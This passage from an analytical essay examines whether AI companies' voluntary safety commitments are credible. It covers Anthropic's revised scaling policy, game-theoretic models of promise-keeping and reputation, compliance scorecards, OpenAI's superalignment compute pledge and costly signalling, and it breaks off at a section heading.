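The remaining promises also depend on what counts as "highly capable", which Anthropic ties to its threshold for automated research. In version 3.0 the threshold was the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The current version also counts a dramatic acceleration in overall progress. Since July Anthropic has specified that constant or slowing progress would not qualify, even if it would have been much slower without AI. The company says it wants to detect runaway self-improvement and has found this hard to define. But it is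 changing the conditions under which its own promise applies when it can already see what its models can do.

The new weapons threshold shows why it can be hard to tell whether an amendment weakens a promise. Version 3.0 covered models that could "significantly help" moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Since May, a model has to be able to replace scarce world-class specialists, which is probably a higher bar. But the bar for harm is lower, because the harm once had to be far worse than that of COVID-19 and now only has to be comparable.

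### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' reply

Anthropic's central argument is that a lone pause might make the world less safe. Firstpost reported that the company told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor also quotes a board member saying that the new system avoids "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast because he knows that he will want to steer towards the Sirens when he hears them. The board member presents the lack of such a constraint as an advantage, but Kydland and Prescott would ask what the company expects to do when it is tempted to break a promise.

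Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some conclude no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. A commenter under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that if Anthropic meant its promise to be conditional on rivals, it could have made it so from the start.

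The footnote in version 2 partly answers this, since it mentioned rivals, but it also makes the rewrite harder to justify. Anthropic already had an exception for competitors that pressed ahead unsafely, and using it would have required a public admission about the risks. The company instead removed the general promise when, by its own account, no competitor had yet put it in that position.

This may be a case of time inconsistency. Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and a promise to pause is easy to make while the dangerous thresholds are far away. Only two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic admitted that it was having difficulty ruling out one of those thresholds. But it may also have learned from experience. It had hoped its policy would set an example for other developers, and it says it now sees too little regulation to rely on. The timing fits both explanations, because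 a company is most likely to discover the flaws in a rule just before it has to follow it.

### The case for flexibility

Some of Anthropic's early rules worked badly. The three-month limit on evaluations left its teams too little time to improve the tests. Anthropic also called for stricter safeguards once a model reached a certain level of ability to copy itself and survive on its own, then decided that this level was not dangerous enough to justify them. If the company had bound itself permanently to these rules in 2023, it would have wasted effort on the wrong precautions.

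Whether a fixed rule is better than discretion depends on how often the rule is wrong and how often the developer would misuse its discretion. Suppose that when a rule requires a pause, there is a 60% chance that the pause is needed and benefits society by 10 units, and a 40% chance that it does 5 units of harm. Always following the rule then gives an average net benefit of 6 − 2 = 4. A developer that paused only when needed would average 6. If the developer would do this with probability h and otherwise never pause, discretion averages 6h, so the rule is better when h is below two thirds.

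As g rises, h probably falls, because a developer gives up more by pausing just when a pause might be needed. Better tests improve the rule by reducing needless pauses. A developer could reasonably keep discretion over testing methods, since it is still learning about them and has less to gain from cheating there. It could then bind itself more tightly on the decision to release a dangerous model.

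The claim that pausing alone would let careless companies take the lead is harder to assess. If a careful developer stops for a year, its rivals will probably overtake it, and it may lose its influence and the money for its safety research. A short delay is less damaging, and Anthropic itself postponed training its next model by at least six weeks in November 2026.

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, also weakens the argument for staying ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field" and that a company that is behind can still pull others towards safer practices, though less powerfully. Every developer can also make the argument about careless rivals. Three developers who would each pause if the others did will all carry on if each assumes that the others will not pause.

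Amodei calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This promise sets no test or date and relies on discretion alone. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei does not explain how he would find out he was wrong, or why he would then stop.

### Does a revisable promise bind anyone?

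A promise that a company can rewrite whenever it likes binds it only weakly. Amending the promise openly still does the company some harm, as when Anthropic had to explain itself and got bad press. But the right to amend gives a developer a second way out of a promise, besides breaking it, and it will take whichever harms it less.

In the running example, a secret breach has an expected cost of $2.5bn. If openly amending the promise costs the developer only $1bn in lost goodwill, it will amend once g exceeds $1bn. An outside evaluator who makes secret breaches riskier cannot change that. The developer will still keep the promise when little is at stake, and the promise protects outsiders from being deceived because they know which rules the company claims to follow at any moment, but they cannot count on those rules lasting through a crisis.

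### Promises that depend on rivals

A developer could instead promise to hold back only if its rivals do the same. Suppose breaking a promise to hold back gains the developer $2bn when rivals hold back and $10bn when they press on, with an expected loss of $2.5bn in either case. The developer would keep the conditional promise, because it applies only when the gain is $2bn, but would break an unconditional one whenever a rival pressed on. Outsiders therefore have more reason to believe the conditional promise, although it covers fewer situations.

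The wording of a promise determines what a developer must do when nobody knows what its rivals are doing. Anthropic promises to delay only if it has "clear evidence" that it is far ahead or "strong evidence" that its competitors are careful, so it has promised no delay if the evidence is unclear.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set the opposite default, keeping safeguards in place when OpenAI had doubts about a rival. OpenAI could reduce them after a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but only if it had rigorously confirmed that this had happened. It also had to judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival. Constantin reported that the company has since begun rewriting its safety rules.

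The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework was looser. The company presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It did not say how many others would have to do so, or how it would decide. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from the same month, made its commitments depend on rivals indirectly. It set its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a rival's release of an equally capable model could take Meta's own model below the threshold.

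Promises that bind only if every competitor behaves well are also fragile, because one careless company releases all the others. If Anthropic has four relevant competitors and each independently has an 80% chance of taking strong precautions, the chance that all four do so is 41%. Developers could talk to establish the facts or agree on a common pace, but Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) warn in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* that such pacts carry risks under competition law.

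Developers can combine a small unconditional promise with a larger conditional one. In November 2026 Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new frontier model to help improve future ones. Its CEO, Amodei, recommended 60 to 90 days in an essay outlining possible legislation, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The gap gives a rough idea of how much further the company might go if its rivals had to do the same. A law would also bind all of them at once, so the company would not have to guess what its rivals were doing.

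### Notice and stated reasons

A developer can also keep the right to amend its promises but bind itself to using that right slowly and in public. Anthropic does some of this. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company publishes the new text and a record of the differences. It also archives old goals. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original wording and target date of a goal on testing the company's safeguards, so readers can confirm that Anthropic set a deadline of 1 January 2027 and reported finishing in October 2026.

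Publication has led to some improvements. After readers pointed out two unclear passages in version 3.0, Anthropic revised both in version 3.1. But Anthropic can publish a new version as late as the day it takes effect, and it announced version 3.0 on the day the old promise lapsed, so critics could respond only afterwards. The largest change also has one of the shortest entries in the policy's changelog, with the description "comprehensive rewrite" and a link to an explanation elsewhere.

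A notice period would make a promise harder to abandon. If the developer would earn its $10bn evenly over a year, waiting 90 days would cost it about $2.5bn. Employees, customers and regulators would also have time to object before it earned anything. If their objections raised the cost of amending the promise from $1bn to $2bn, the developer would no longer amend it for a $2bn gain, which the delay would reduce to about $1.5bn. It would still amend the promise for a $10bn gain, and would come out more than $5bn ahead.

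Notice also has to start early enough, because a developer that sees worrying test results before anyone else can announce an amendment at once and present it as routine. It could rule this out by promising that amendments will never apply to models already in training. An exception for emergencies would be reasonable if someone other than the chief executive had to approve it. Anthropic plans to publish a framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). It could include such a rule from the start, before it knows which of its models the rule would hold back.

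## Reputation and the public record of kept and broken promises

If a developer breaks one promise, people may not believe its next one. Because customers, recruits and regulators deal with a developer year after year, much of the loss L is trust it would have had later. The more the developer cares about the future, the more that loss deters it.

### The value of being trusted later

Suppose that being trusted is worth v to a developer each year, and that the developer gives each year a weight of δ (a number between 0 and 1) relative to the year before. At δ = 0.9, a dollar next year counts as 90 cents today, and a dollar the year after as 81 cents. If the public never again trusts a developer that it has caught breaking a promise, being caught costs the developer

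δv + δ²v + δ³v + … = δv/(1 − δ)

For a developer without scruples (m = 0), the condition for keeping a promise then becomes

g ≤ pδv/(1 − δ)

In this example, a year of trust is worth 1 (v = 1) and outsiders catch a broken promise one time in five (p = 0.2). For a patient developer with δ = 0.9, future trust is worth 9 and the expected loss from breaking a promise is 1.8, so it keeps its word if breaking it would gain less than 1.8 years' worth of trust. For an impatient developer with δ = 0.5, future trust is worth only 1 and the expected loss is 0.2. Even if outsiders were certain to catch the impatient developer, its expected loss would rise only to 1, so it would still have less reason to keep its word than the patient one.

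A developer can have a low δ without being impatient, because δ also reflects the chance that trust will still matter next year. Suppose a developer would normally give next year a weight of 0.9 but sees a 44% chance each year that some company will gain a decisive lead. Customers' goodwill would then stop mattering to the developer, since it would not need goodwill if it had won and goodwill could not save it if it had lost. Its effective weight is 0.9 × 0.56, or about 0.5. A company that tells investors the next two years will settle the race therefore gives others a reason to doubt its long-term promises.

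By contrast, if trust becomes worth 50% more each year, a developer with δ = 0.5 behaves as if δ were 0.75, and its expected loss rises from 0.2 to 0.6. A developer that expects to sell AI services for decades has a lot of future trust to protect.

The formula also assumes that the public never forgives. If trust returns after three years, the patient developer loses 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 = 2.44 instead of 9 when caught, and its expected loss falls from 1.8 to 0.49.

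### Careless developers with clean records

If everyone knows which year will be the final one, the argument for keeping promises can fail. A developer without scruples breaks its promise in the final year because it has no later trust to lose. The public expects this and withholds its trust that year, whatever the developer did before. The developer then has no future trust to protect in the second-to-last year either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year.

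Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that a little doubt about the developer's type can prevent this. They modelled a chain store that faces possible competitors in one town after another. A store that would rather share a market than fight a price war may still fight the early entrants, so that later ones suspect it prefers fighting. That suspicion is worth less to the store as fewer towns remain, and eventually it shares the market.

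A careless developer can similarly keep its early promises to pass as careful, then break one when the gain exceeds what its reputation is still worth. In the earlier example, half of all developers were careful, and the public would trust a developer only if there was at least a 70% chance that it was careful. If every careless developer keeps its small promises, a clean record of any length leaves that chance at 50%.

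Outsiders can learn more from the record if careless developers sometimes break small promises. Suppose careless developers break each one 30% of the time and outsiders notice every breach. Three kept promises then raise the chance that a developer is careful to 74%. If outsiders notice only one breach in five, they need 14 promises without a discovered breach to pass 70%. Poor detection therefore weakens reputation because developers risk less by breaking a promise and a clean record is weaker evidence that they are careful.

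### Scoring the White House commitments

Someone has to compile the record before anyone can act on it. The most systematic attempt so far is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), who scored the 16 companies that had signed the 2023 White House commitments by summer 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and counted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

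As Wang and colleagues reported in the published abstract, the average score was 52%. OpenAI came top with 83%, while Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored 13%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. (The results section of a longer version gives 22.9%, but only 17% fits the individual scores it describes.)

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company had done what the indicator describes, which does not prove a breach. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything about their own conduct, and a company may have excellent security but withhold the details to avoid helping thieves. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but they note that at least one company met each security indicator, so the others could probably have disclosed something safely.

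Zeros on bug bounties are harder to excuse. A bug bounty is a payment to outsiders who report flaws, so a company that keeps one secret will receive few reports. Eight companies scored zero on the commitment to encourage such reports, and the average was 34%. Outsiders can infer more from silence here, because disclosing a bounty has little downside for the company and helps the programme work.

High scores should be read with similar care. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated audio and images, but half made no models that produce either and mostly received the points automatically. The eight that made such models averaged 84%. Wang and colleagues also credited Meta with protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although they noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

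The scores also do not show that the commitments changed anyone's behaviour. Every company reported its models' capabilities, but companies have commercial reasons to do that anyway. A company could have scored 80% by continuing as it had before it signed. Measuring the effect would require comparing a signatory's practices with its earlier ones or with those of similar companies that had not signed.

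Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show compliance, and suggest that companies publish a progress report after six months. The White House accord of September 2026 follows this advice only in part. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, the results of the outside assessments go to a committee of each company's board. Unless the results are also published, they will inform directors without adding to the public record.

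### Grading companies against each other

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers a wider range of conduct. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. It organised the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, each deciding how much weight to give an indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

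The table compares the results with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in December 2025. The scale runs from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

| Company | Score, December 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D− |
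| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D− |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 | F |

The July report found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to stop if their models approached dangerous thresholds. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic's overall score barely moved between the two editions, even though the company dropped its general promise to pause in that time. The institute averages six areas, so improvements elsewhere can hide a broken or weakened promise. If the reviewers had given Anthropic an F on safety frameworks instead of a B−, its score would have fallen to about 2.2, and it would still have ranked second.

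An overall grade of this kind helps a customer see which company takes more precautions, but a dated list of past promises and what happened to each would be more useful for judging whether to believe a particular promise.

The grades also depend on what companies choose to disclose. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it cannot verify individual claims and must assume official reports are true. It keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether a C reflects agreement or an average of an A and an F. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the panel includes several prominent researchers and advocates with serious concerns about advanced AI. A less worried panel might have given higher grades. The finding that companies weakened their promises depends less on the panel's outlook, because anyone can compare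 the old wording with the new.

Mistral objected most clearly to the Index, telling AFP, in a report carried by NDTV, that it did not suit the company's approach. Mistral publishes its models' weights, and told Axios that its customers can add the safety controls they need and that outsiders can examine open models. The objection has some merit on openness, because anyone can test a published model without the developer's permission. But publishing weights does not reveal how Mistral decides whether a model is safe to publish, and Mistral cannot take the weights back afterwards.

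Other companies' responses date from the December edition. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Google DeepMind said it would "continue to innovate on safety and governance at pace with capabilities", and that xAI replied "Legacy media lies" in what looked like an automated message. An OpenAI spokesperson told reporters that the company shares its safety frameworks, evaluations and research, according to The American Bazaar. None of the three companies disputed a specific finding in these replies.

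In early December 2026, the Future of Life Institute's home page still listed the July edition as its latest, so the grades do not yet reflect the Hugging Face break-in or the autumn's pauses.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could keep control of AI much more capable than themselves. It pledged to give this work 20% of the computing power it had at the time, and hoped to solve the problem within four years (Fortune, 2024). The promise was unusually specific in naming an amount and a purpose, but outsiders could not see how OpenAI allocated its chips.

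The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Goldman (2024) relayed a report that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would move its work to other research groups. Four days later Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited people familiar with the team's work who said it had never received what it was promised. According to Quartz's summary, managers had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and its allocation had never come close to 20%. Quartz added that OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment. In April 2026 the New Yorker put the team's share at about 1–2%, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew.

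These accounts rely on insiders, and OpenAI has not published figures that would confirm or refute them. The percentages may also be shares of different totals. The pledge covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023, and its total has grown since. If the total had tripled, the pledged amount would be about 7% of it. OpenAI could also have planned to provide most of the pledged computing power later in the four years. But it closed the team after ten months, and the reported refusals suggest that researchers wanted more than they were getting. OpenAI most likely fell well short of its pledge, though outsiders cannot say by exactly how much.

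Outsiders learned of the alleged shortfall only because people who knew the allocation talked about it, after the team's leaders had left. Other evidence about OpenAI has taken longer to emerge. In 2025 two nonprofit watchdogs compiled "The OpenAI Files" from legal documents, press coverage and insiders' accounts (Fortune, 2025). The New Yorker investigation drew on memos in which colleagues of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recorded alleged deceptions, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026).

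One dispute concerns the promise in OpenAI's Charter to assist a safety-conscious rival that came close to AGI first. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, says that in 2019 he found a clause in its deal with Microsoft that let Microsoft block any merger, and that he read it aloud to Altman, who had denied that it existed. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI #16* that Altman says he does not remember this. If Amodei is right, the public did not know for years that Microsoft could stop OpenAI from keeping part of its promise.

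Such delays make discovery less of a deterrent. If a loss arrives seven years after the breach, a developer with δ = 0.9 counts it at 48% of its value, and one with δ = 0.5 counts it at less than 1%.

### Late documents at Google and xAI

A missed publication date is much easier to detect than a failure to allocate promised chips, because anyone can see that the document has not been published. A company that misses a date is almost certain to be noticed, so the most likely explanations are that it expected little punishment, was disorganised or read the promise differently.

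The Seoul signatories had until the next AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025, to publish their safety frameworks. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft that month and said it would finish a revised version within three months. TechCrunch reported in May that xAI had missed that deadline. In July xAI released Grok 4, its most capable model at the time, without a safety report. It published both the revised framework and a report on the model in late August, so customers had been using Grok 4 for about six weeks before they could read the developer's own account of its risks.

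Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card, a document describing a model's abilities, limits and tests, about three weeks later. The company told TechCrunch that the first release was experimental. In August, TIME reported that 60 British politicians had signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. The company maintained that it was keeping them.

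The wording partly supports both sides. Signatories promised to be transparent about how they carried out the commitments, with exceptions for security and commercial secrets, but the text set no deadline for reporting on each model. Google could therefore call a release experimental and argue that the report was not yet due, even though the public was already using the model. A promise to publish "before anyone outside the company can use the model" would have left less room for argument.

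Neither company abandoned its document altogether, so public criticism may have had some effect. The wider trend is hard to judge. Researchers at Stanford and other universities publish the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). IBM scored 95 and xAI 14. But the researchers had added new indicators and companies, so the fall does not show that companies became that much more secretive.

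### What happened in the chemical industry

The chemical industry answered public alarm with joint voluntary promises before AI companies did. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the US industry's trade association created the Responsible Care programme. Members had to adopt its codes on safety and pollution, but in the early years no outside body checked that they did, and the association did not punish those that fell short.

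King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions: The Chemical Industry's Responsible Care Program*, compared members of the programme with other chemical companies. They used the toxic emissions data that US law required factories to report, rather than what the programme published about itself. Members did not cut their emissions faster than non-members, and some evidence suggested that they improved more slowly. Companies that polluted more than others in their part of the industry were also more likely to join. A heavy polluter gains more from a respectable label, and without inspections it can have the label without changing much.

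Developers have less reason to keep their promises when they share a reputation. Suppose that a developer's breach destroys public trust worth $5bn, but the public cannot tell five similar developers apart. The loss is then spread across all five, and the developer that broke its promise bears only $1bn of it. If outsiders have a 50% chance of discovering the breach, that developer's expected loss is $0.5bn instead of $2.5bn, so it would now profit from breaking the promise for a gain of $2bn. Rankings like the *AI Safety Index* can help by showing the public which company to blame.

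The Frontier Model Forum is a similar industry club for AI developers. Its members averaged 74% in the White House study, compared with 41% for the other signatories. King and Lenox's findings are a reason to doubt that the Forum caused the difference. Its members are mostly the largest developers, which have more staff to write documents and get more public attention, and they might have scored just as well without it.

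The comparison also has limits. Factories emit pollution every year, so researchers could track small improvements, whereas a safety framework is meant to prevent disasters that may never happen. The chemical association later required outside certification, which suggests that voluntary programmes can become stricter. But researchers could evaluate Responsible Care only because a law already forced factories to report their emissions. Nobody has a comparable record of AI developers' security failures or skipped tests, so Wang and colleagues had to score what companies published.

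### Do customers, investors and staff punish broken promises?

Because the promises are voluntary, punishment has to come mostly from people who do business with the company or work for it.

Many people distrust AI companies but use their products anyway. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 59% of American adults and 55% of the AI experts surveyed said they had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Yet by OpenAI's own figures, ChatGPT grew from about 200 million weekly users in August 2024, three months after the reports about the missing computing power, to 800 million in October 2025. The bad press might have slowed this growth, but any loss of customers was small by comparison.

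Customers sometimes react quickly to a developer's choices. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model without restrictions and lost the contract. OpenAI then reached an agreement with the Pentagon. Sensor Tower, which tracks app use, estimated that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295% in a single day, according to TechCrunch. The news was simple, a rival had just made the opposite choice, and switching was free. But a one-day jump is little evidence of how many users stayed away, and the dispute was about military work, not a broken safety promise. Few customers would follow a story about chip allocations or revised thresholds as closely.

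Investors have even less reason to punish a company for dropping a promise that limits its revenue. They valued Anthropic at $380bn in a funding round in February 2026, less than two weeks before it replaced its general promise to pause. By the end of November the company was worth more than three times as much. Rapid growth in its business probably explains most of the increase, so these figures don't show how the policy change affected its value. But a promise to stop selling or training models is a commercial risk to shareholders, and some may have welcomed its removal. Among investors, breaking a promise could even produce a gain, which belongs in g. They would care more if the breach led to lawsuits, new regulation or a disaster.

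The most visible damage to developers has come from staff leaving. After Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI, Fortune (2024) named eight more researchers who had gone by late August, including John Schulman, one of the company's founders. Mowshowitz thinks the argument over the Microsoft clause matters for understanding why Amodei left. If so, the dispute hurt OpenAI, because Amodei and several colleagues founded Anthropic, now one of its strongest competitors. Researchers who can build a frontier model are scarce and harder to replace than subscribers.

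Resignations over a broken promise have two opposite effects on whether the company keeps its next one. They increase p, because former employees may talk, and the prospect of losing more staff increases L. But the people most likely to resign are also those most likely to object to the next breach from inside, so their departure lowers the company's own reluctance, m. With them gone, the company may also face fewer resignations the next time, so the first breach can make later ones less damaging to the company.

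## Costly actions as evidence of intent

When a developer's promises are easy to make and its record is patchy, outsiders can still look at what it gives up. A costly signal is an action that reveals whether a developer is careful or careless, because a careless developer would lose more by taking it.

### When a delay reveals a careful developer

The economist Michael Spence developed the idea in a 1973 paper about job applicants. Employers cannot see how able an applicant is. But if less able people find studying harder, a degree can reveal ability even when the course taught nothing useful. The same reasoning applies to a developer that delays a model. If v is the value of being trusted, the delay reveals a careful developer when

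cost to the careful ≤ v < cost to the careless

In a hypothetical example, a six-month delay costs a careful developer $1bn and a careless one $3bn. If the public's trust is worth $2bn to each, the careful developer gains $1bn by delaying, while the careless one would lose $1bn. Only the careful one delays, so the public can safely trust a developer that does. If trust is worth $4bn, both gain by delaying, so the public can't use the delay to tell them apart.

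Both developers might lose the same $5bn in sales during those six months. The careful developer values the extra testing at $4bn, so its net cost is $1bn. The careless one ignores harm to strangers and values the testing at only $2bn, so its net cost is $3bn. An outsider who knew only that a delay had cost $5bn in sales could not tell which type of developer had delayed. Yoder (2026) makes a similar point in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* about states that want to show peaceful intentions. A credible signal has to be costly to a hypothetical dishonest sender, but it need not cost an honest one anything.

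Trust becomes more valuable when a company is about to sell shares or when politicians threaten to regulate it, so a delay that used to show that a developer was careful may no longer do so. If trust is worth $4bn (v = $4bn) and the cost of a delay rises in proportion to its length, a careful developer could set itself apart by waiting slightly more than eight months. That would cost it about $1.3bn, while the same delay would cost a careless developer just over $4bn.

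Real developers vary too much for any action to separate the careful from the careless perfectly. An action's strength as evidence of intent depends on how much more likely a careful developer is to take it than a careless one. In the earlier example, as with claims of safety, a delay that every careful developer would choose persuades the public only if at most about 43% of careless developers would copy it.

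### Four kinds of cost

*Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), a brief from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, applies four kinds of costly signal to AI. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), Quek derives the same four from two questions: whether the sender incurs the cost now or later, and whether its size depends on what happens afterwards. The examples in the table are invented.

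| Kind of cost | When the developer pays | Example | Effect on later incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks the promise | It signs contracts that entitle customers to refunds if it releases a model without an outside review. | Raises L, the loss from a discovered breach |
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | It spends $5bn on a secure testing centre. | None in the pure case; the spending can only reveal type |
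| Installment | Later, whatever it does | It undertakes to spend a fixed share of its computing power on monitoring every year. | Little, and it may stop paying |
| Reducible | Now, but it can recover the money | It deposits $5bn with a trustee, who returns it if no breach comes to light. | Raises L, because a discovered breach forfeits the deposit |

The difference affects whether the condition g ≤ pL + m holds. The developer in the running example had g = $2bn, p = 0.2, L = $5bn and no scruples (m = 0), so it broke its promise. A $5bn deposit raises L to $10bn and the expected loss, pL, to $2bn, which is just enough to make it keep the promise. If it spent the $5bn on a testing centre instead, the expected loss would stay at $1bn. The centre could still lower g, because a developer that already owns one saves less by skipping tests.

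CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender is penalized if it backs down. That definition fits tied hands but not sunk costs, which the sender can't recover whether or not it backs down. The brief's examples of reducible costs include investment in more interpretable models, whose workings people can follow more easily. A developer might recover that money because such models are easier to repair and sell, even if it broke every safety promise. The investment would then be some evidence of the developer's priorities, but it wouldn't give the developer a reason to keep its promises.

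Quek points out that a sender may stop paying installment costs, so it may need tied hands as well. OpenAI's monitoring is an example of such a cost. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) puts the overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, meaning the computing power that runs the monitored models. This is less than 20% of all OpenAI's computing power, but it recurs for as long as the monitoring continues. OpenAI could reduce the monitoring next year without outsiders noticing.

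*Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) follows the Cold War strategist Thomas Schelling in defining tying one's hands as making a commitment impossible or excessively costly to break. Few promises by AI developers meet that standard. When Anthropic softened its pledge to pause, Axios (2026) observed that the company had built its brand on being the industry's safety-first lab. That brand made the change embarrassing but not excessively costly.

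Quek also tested how people respond to each kind of cost, and found that sunk, installment and tied-hands costs made a signal more credible only when they were high, while reducible costs did so even when they were low. These experiments measured whether people believed the sender, not whether they were right to, and they concerned disputes between states. If the result carries over to companies, a developer could win trust with a small deposit that it expects to get back.

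### The chatbot that Anthropic held back

The brief's case study of language models compares actions by two companies. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a "system card", a document describing the model's risks and the tests OpenAI had run. Researchers welcomed it, but Imbrie, Daniels and Toner judged it less successful as a signal of commitment to safety because OpenAI's release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. ChatGPT had alarmed competitors, and Google created a "green lane" to get products through its internal reviews faster.

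According to Perrigo's TIME profile, *Inside Anthropic*, the company finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022 but kept testing it instead of releasing it. ChatGPT came out about three months later, and Claude in March 2023. The brief classed the lost revenue as an installment cost and concluded that, by waiting until another company had released a similarly capable product, Anthropic had shown it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have caused.

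This comparison caused trouble because Toner sat on OpenAI's board. Futurism, relaying the New York Times, reported that Sam Altman reprimanded her and said the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. Axios (2023) described the brief as one source of the tension between Altman and the board, which dismissed him that November and soon had to take him back. Altman's reported complaint about harm to OpenAI has no bearing on whether the brief read Anthropic's motives correctly. CSET's director, Dewey Murdick, was more cautious than the brief, telling Axios that the jury was "still out" on how well such signalling by companies was working.

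Perrigo writes that the delay probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) quotes Amodei calling it "very commercially expensive". But the delay is evidence of Anthropic's intent only to the extent that Anthropic expected that cost when it decided to wait. Hardly anyone foresaw how popular chatbots would become, and even OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a modest "research preview". According to Perrigo, Amodei knew that releasing Claude could bring fame and fortune, but he may still have expected to give up far less than he did.

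The delay has several other possible explanations. Anthropic had about 50 employees and may not have been ready to serve millions of users. It may also have expected to profit from a reputation for restraint. Some of its earliest money came from investors connected to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Its policy chief, Jack Clark, told Perrigo that the company's essential bet was that "a safer technology makes more money". If he is right, caution costs Anthropic less than it seems to, which makes it weaker evidence of the company's intent. An analysis from Fudan University argues that Anthropic has built a safety narrative that reinforces its market position. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute says the company used a "veneer of safety" to market itself.

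One weakness of the marketing explanation is that the public did not know about Claude in the summer of 2022, so holding it back could not win public trust at the time. Staff and investors knew more, and Anthropic could hope to publicize the delay later, but a company interested only in appearances would probably have chosen something more visible. On balance, the delay is reasonable evidence that Anthropic's leaders were then willing to give up some money for safety, though probably not the billions the delay eventually cost.

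Anthropic's earlier delay is weaker evidence of what the company would do next. In March 2024 it released Claude 3, by some measures the most capable model available to the public. People who thought the delay meant Anthropic would never advance the frontier of AI capabilities had read too much into it. Anthropic may have waited because it was worried about starting a race, and that reason was gone once ChatGPT had started one. Yoder describes a similar difficulty between states, where the receiver of a friendly gesture often cannot tell which issue motivated it.

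Some observers have speculated that OpenAI heard about Claude and hurried as a result. If so, Anthropic's delay failed to slow the race, but that would not make it insincere. Amodei told Perrigo that he suspected the decision was right but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

### The pauses of 2026

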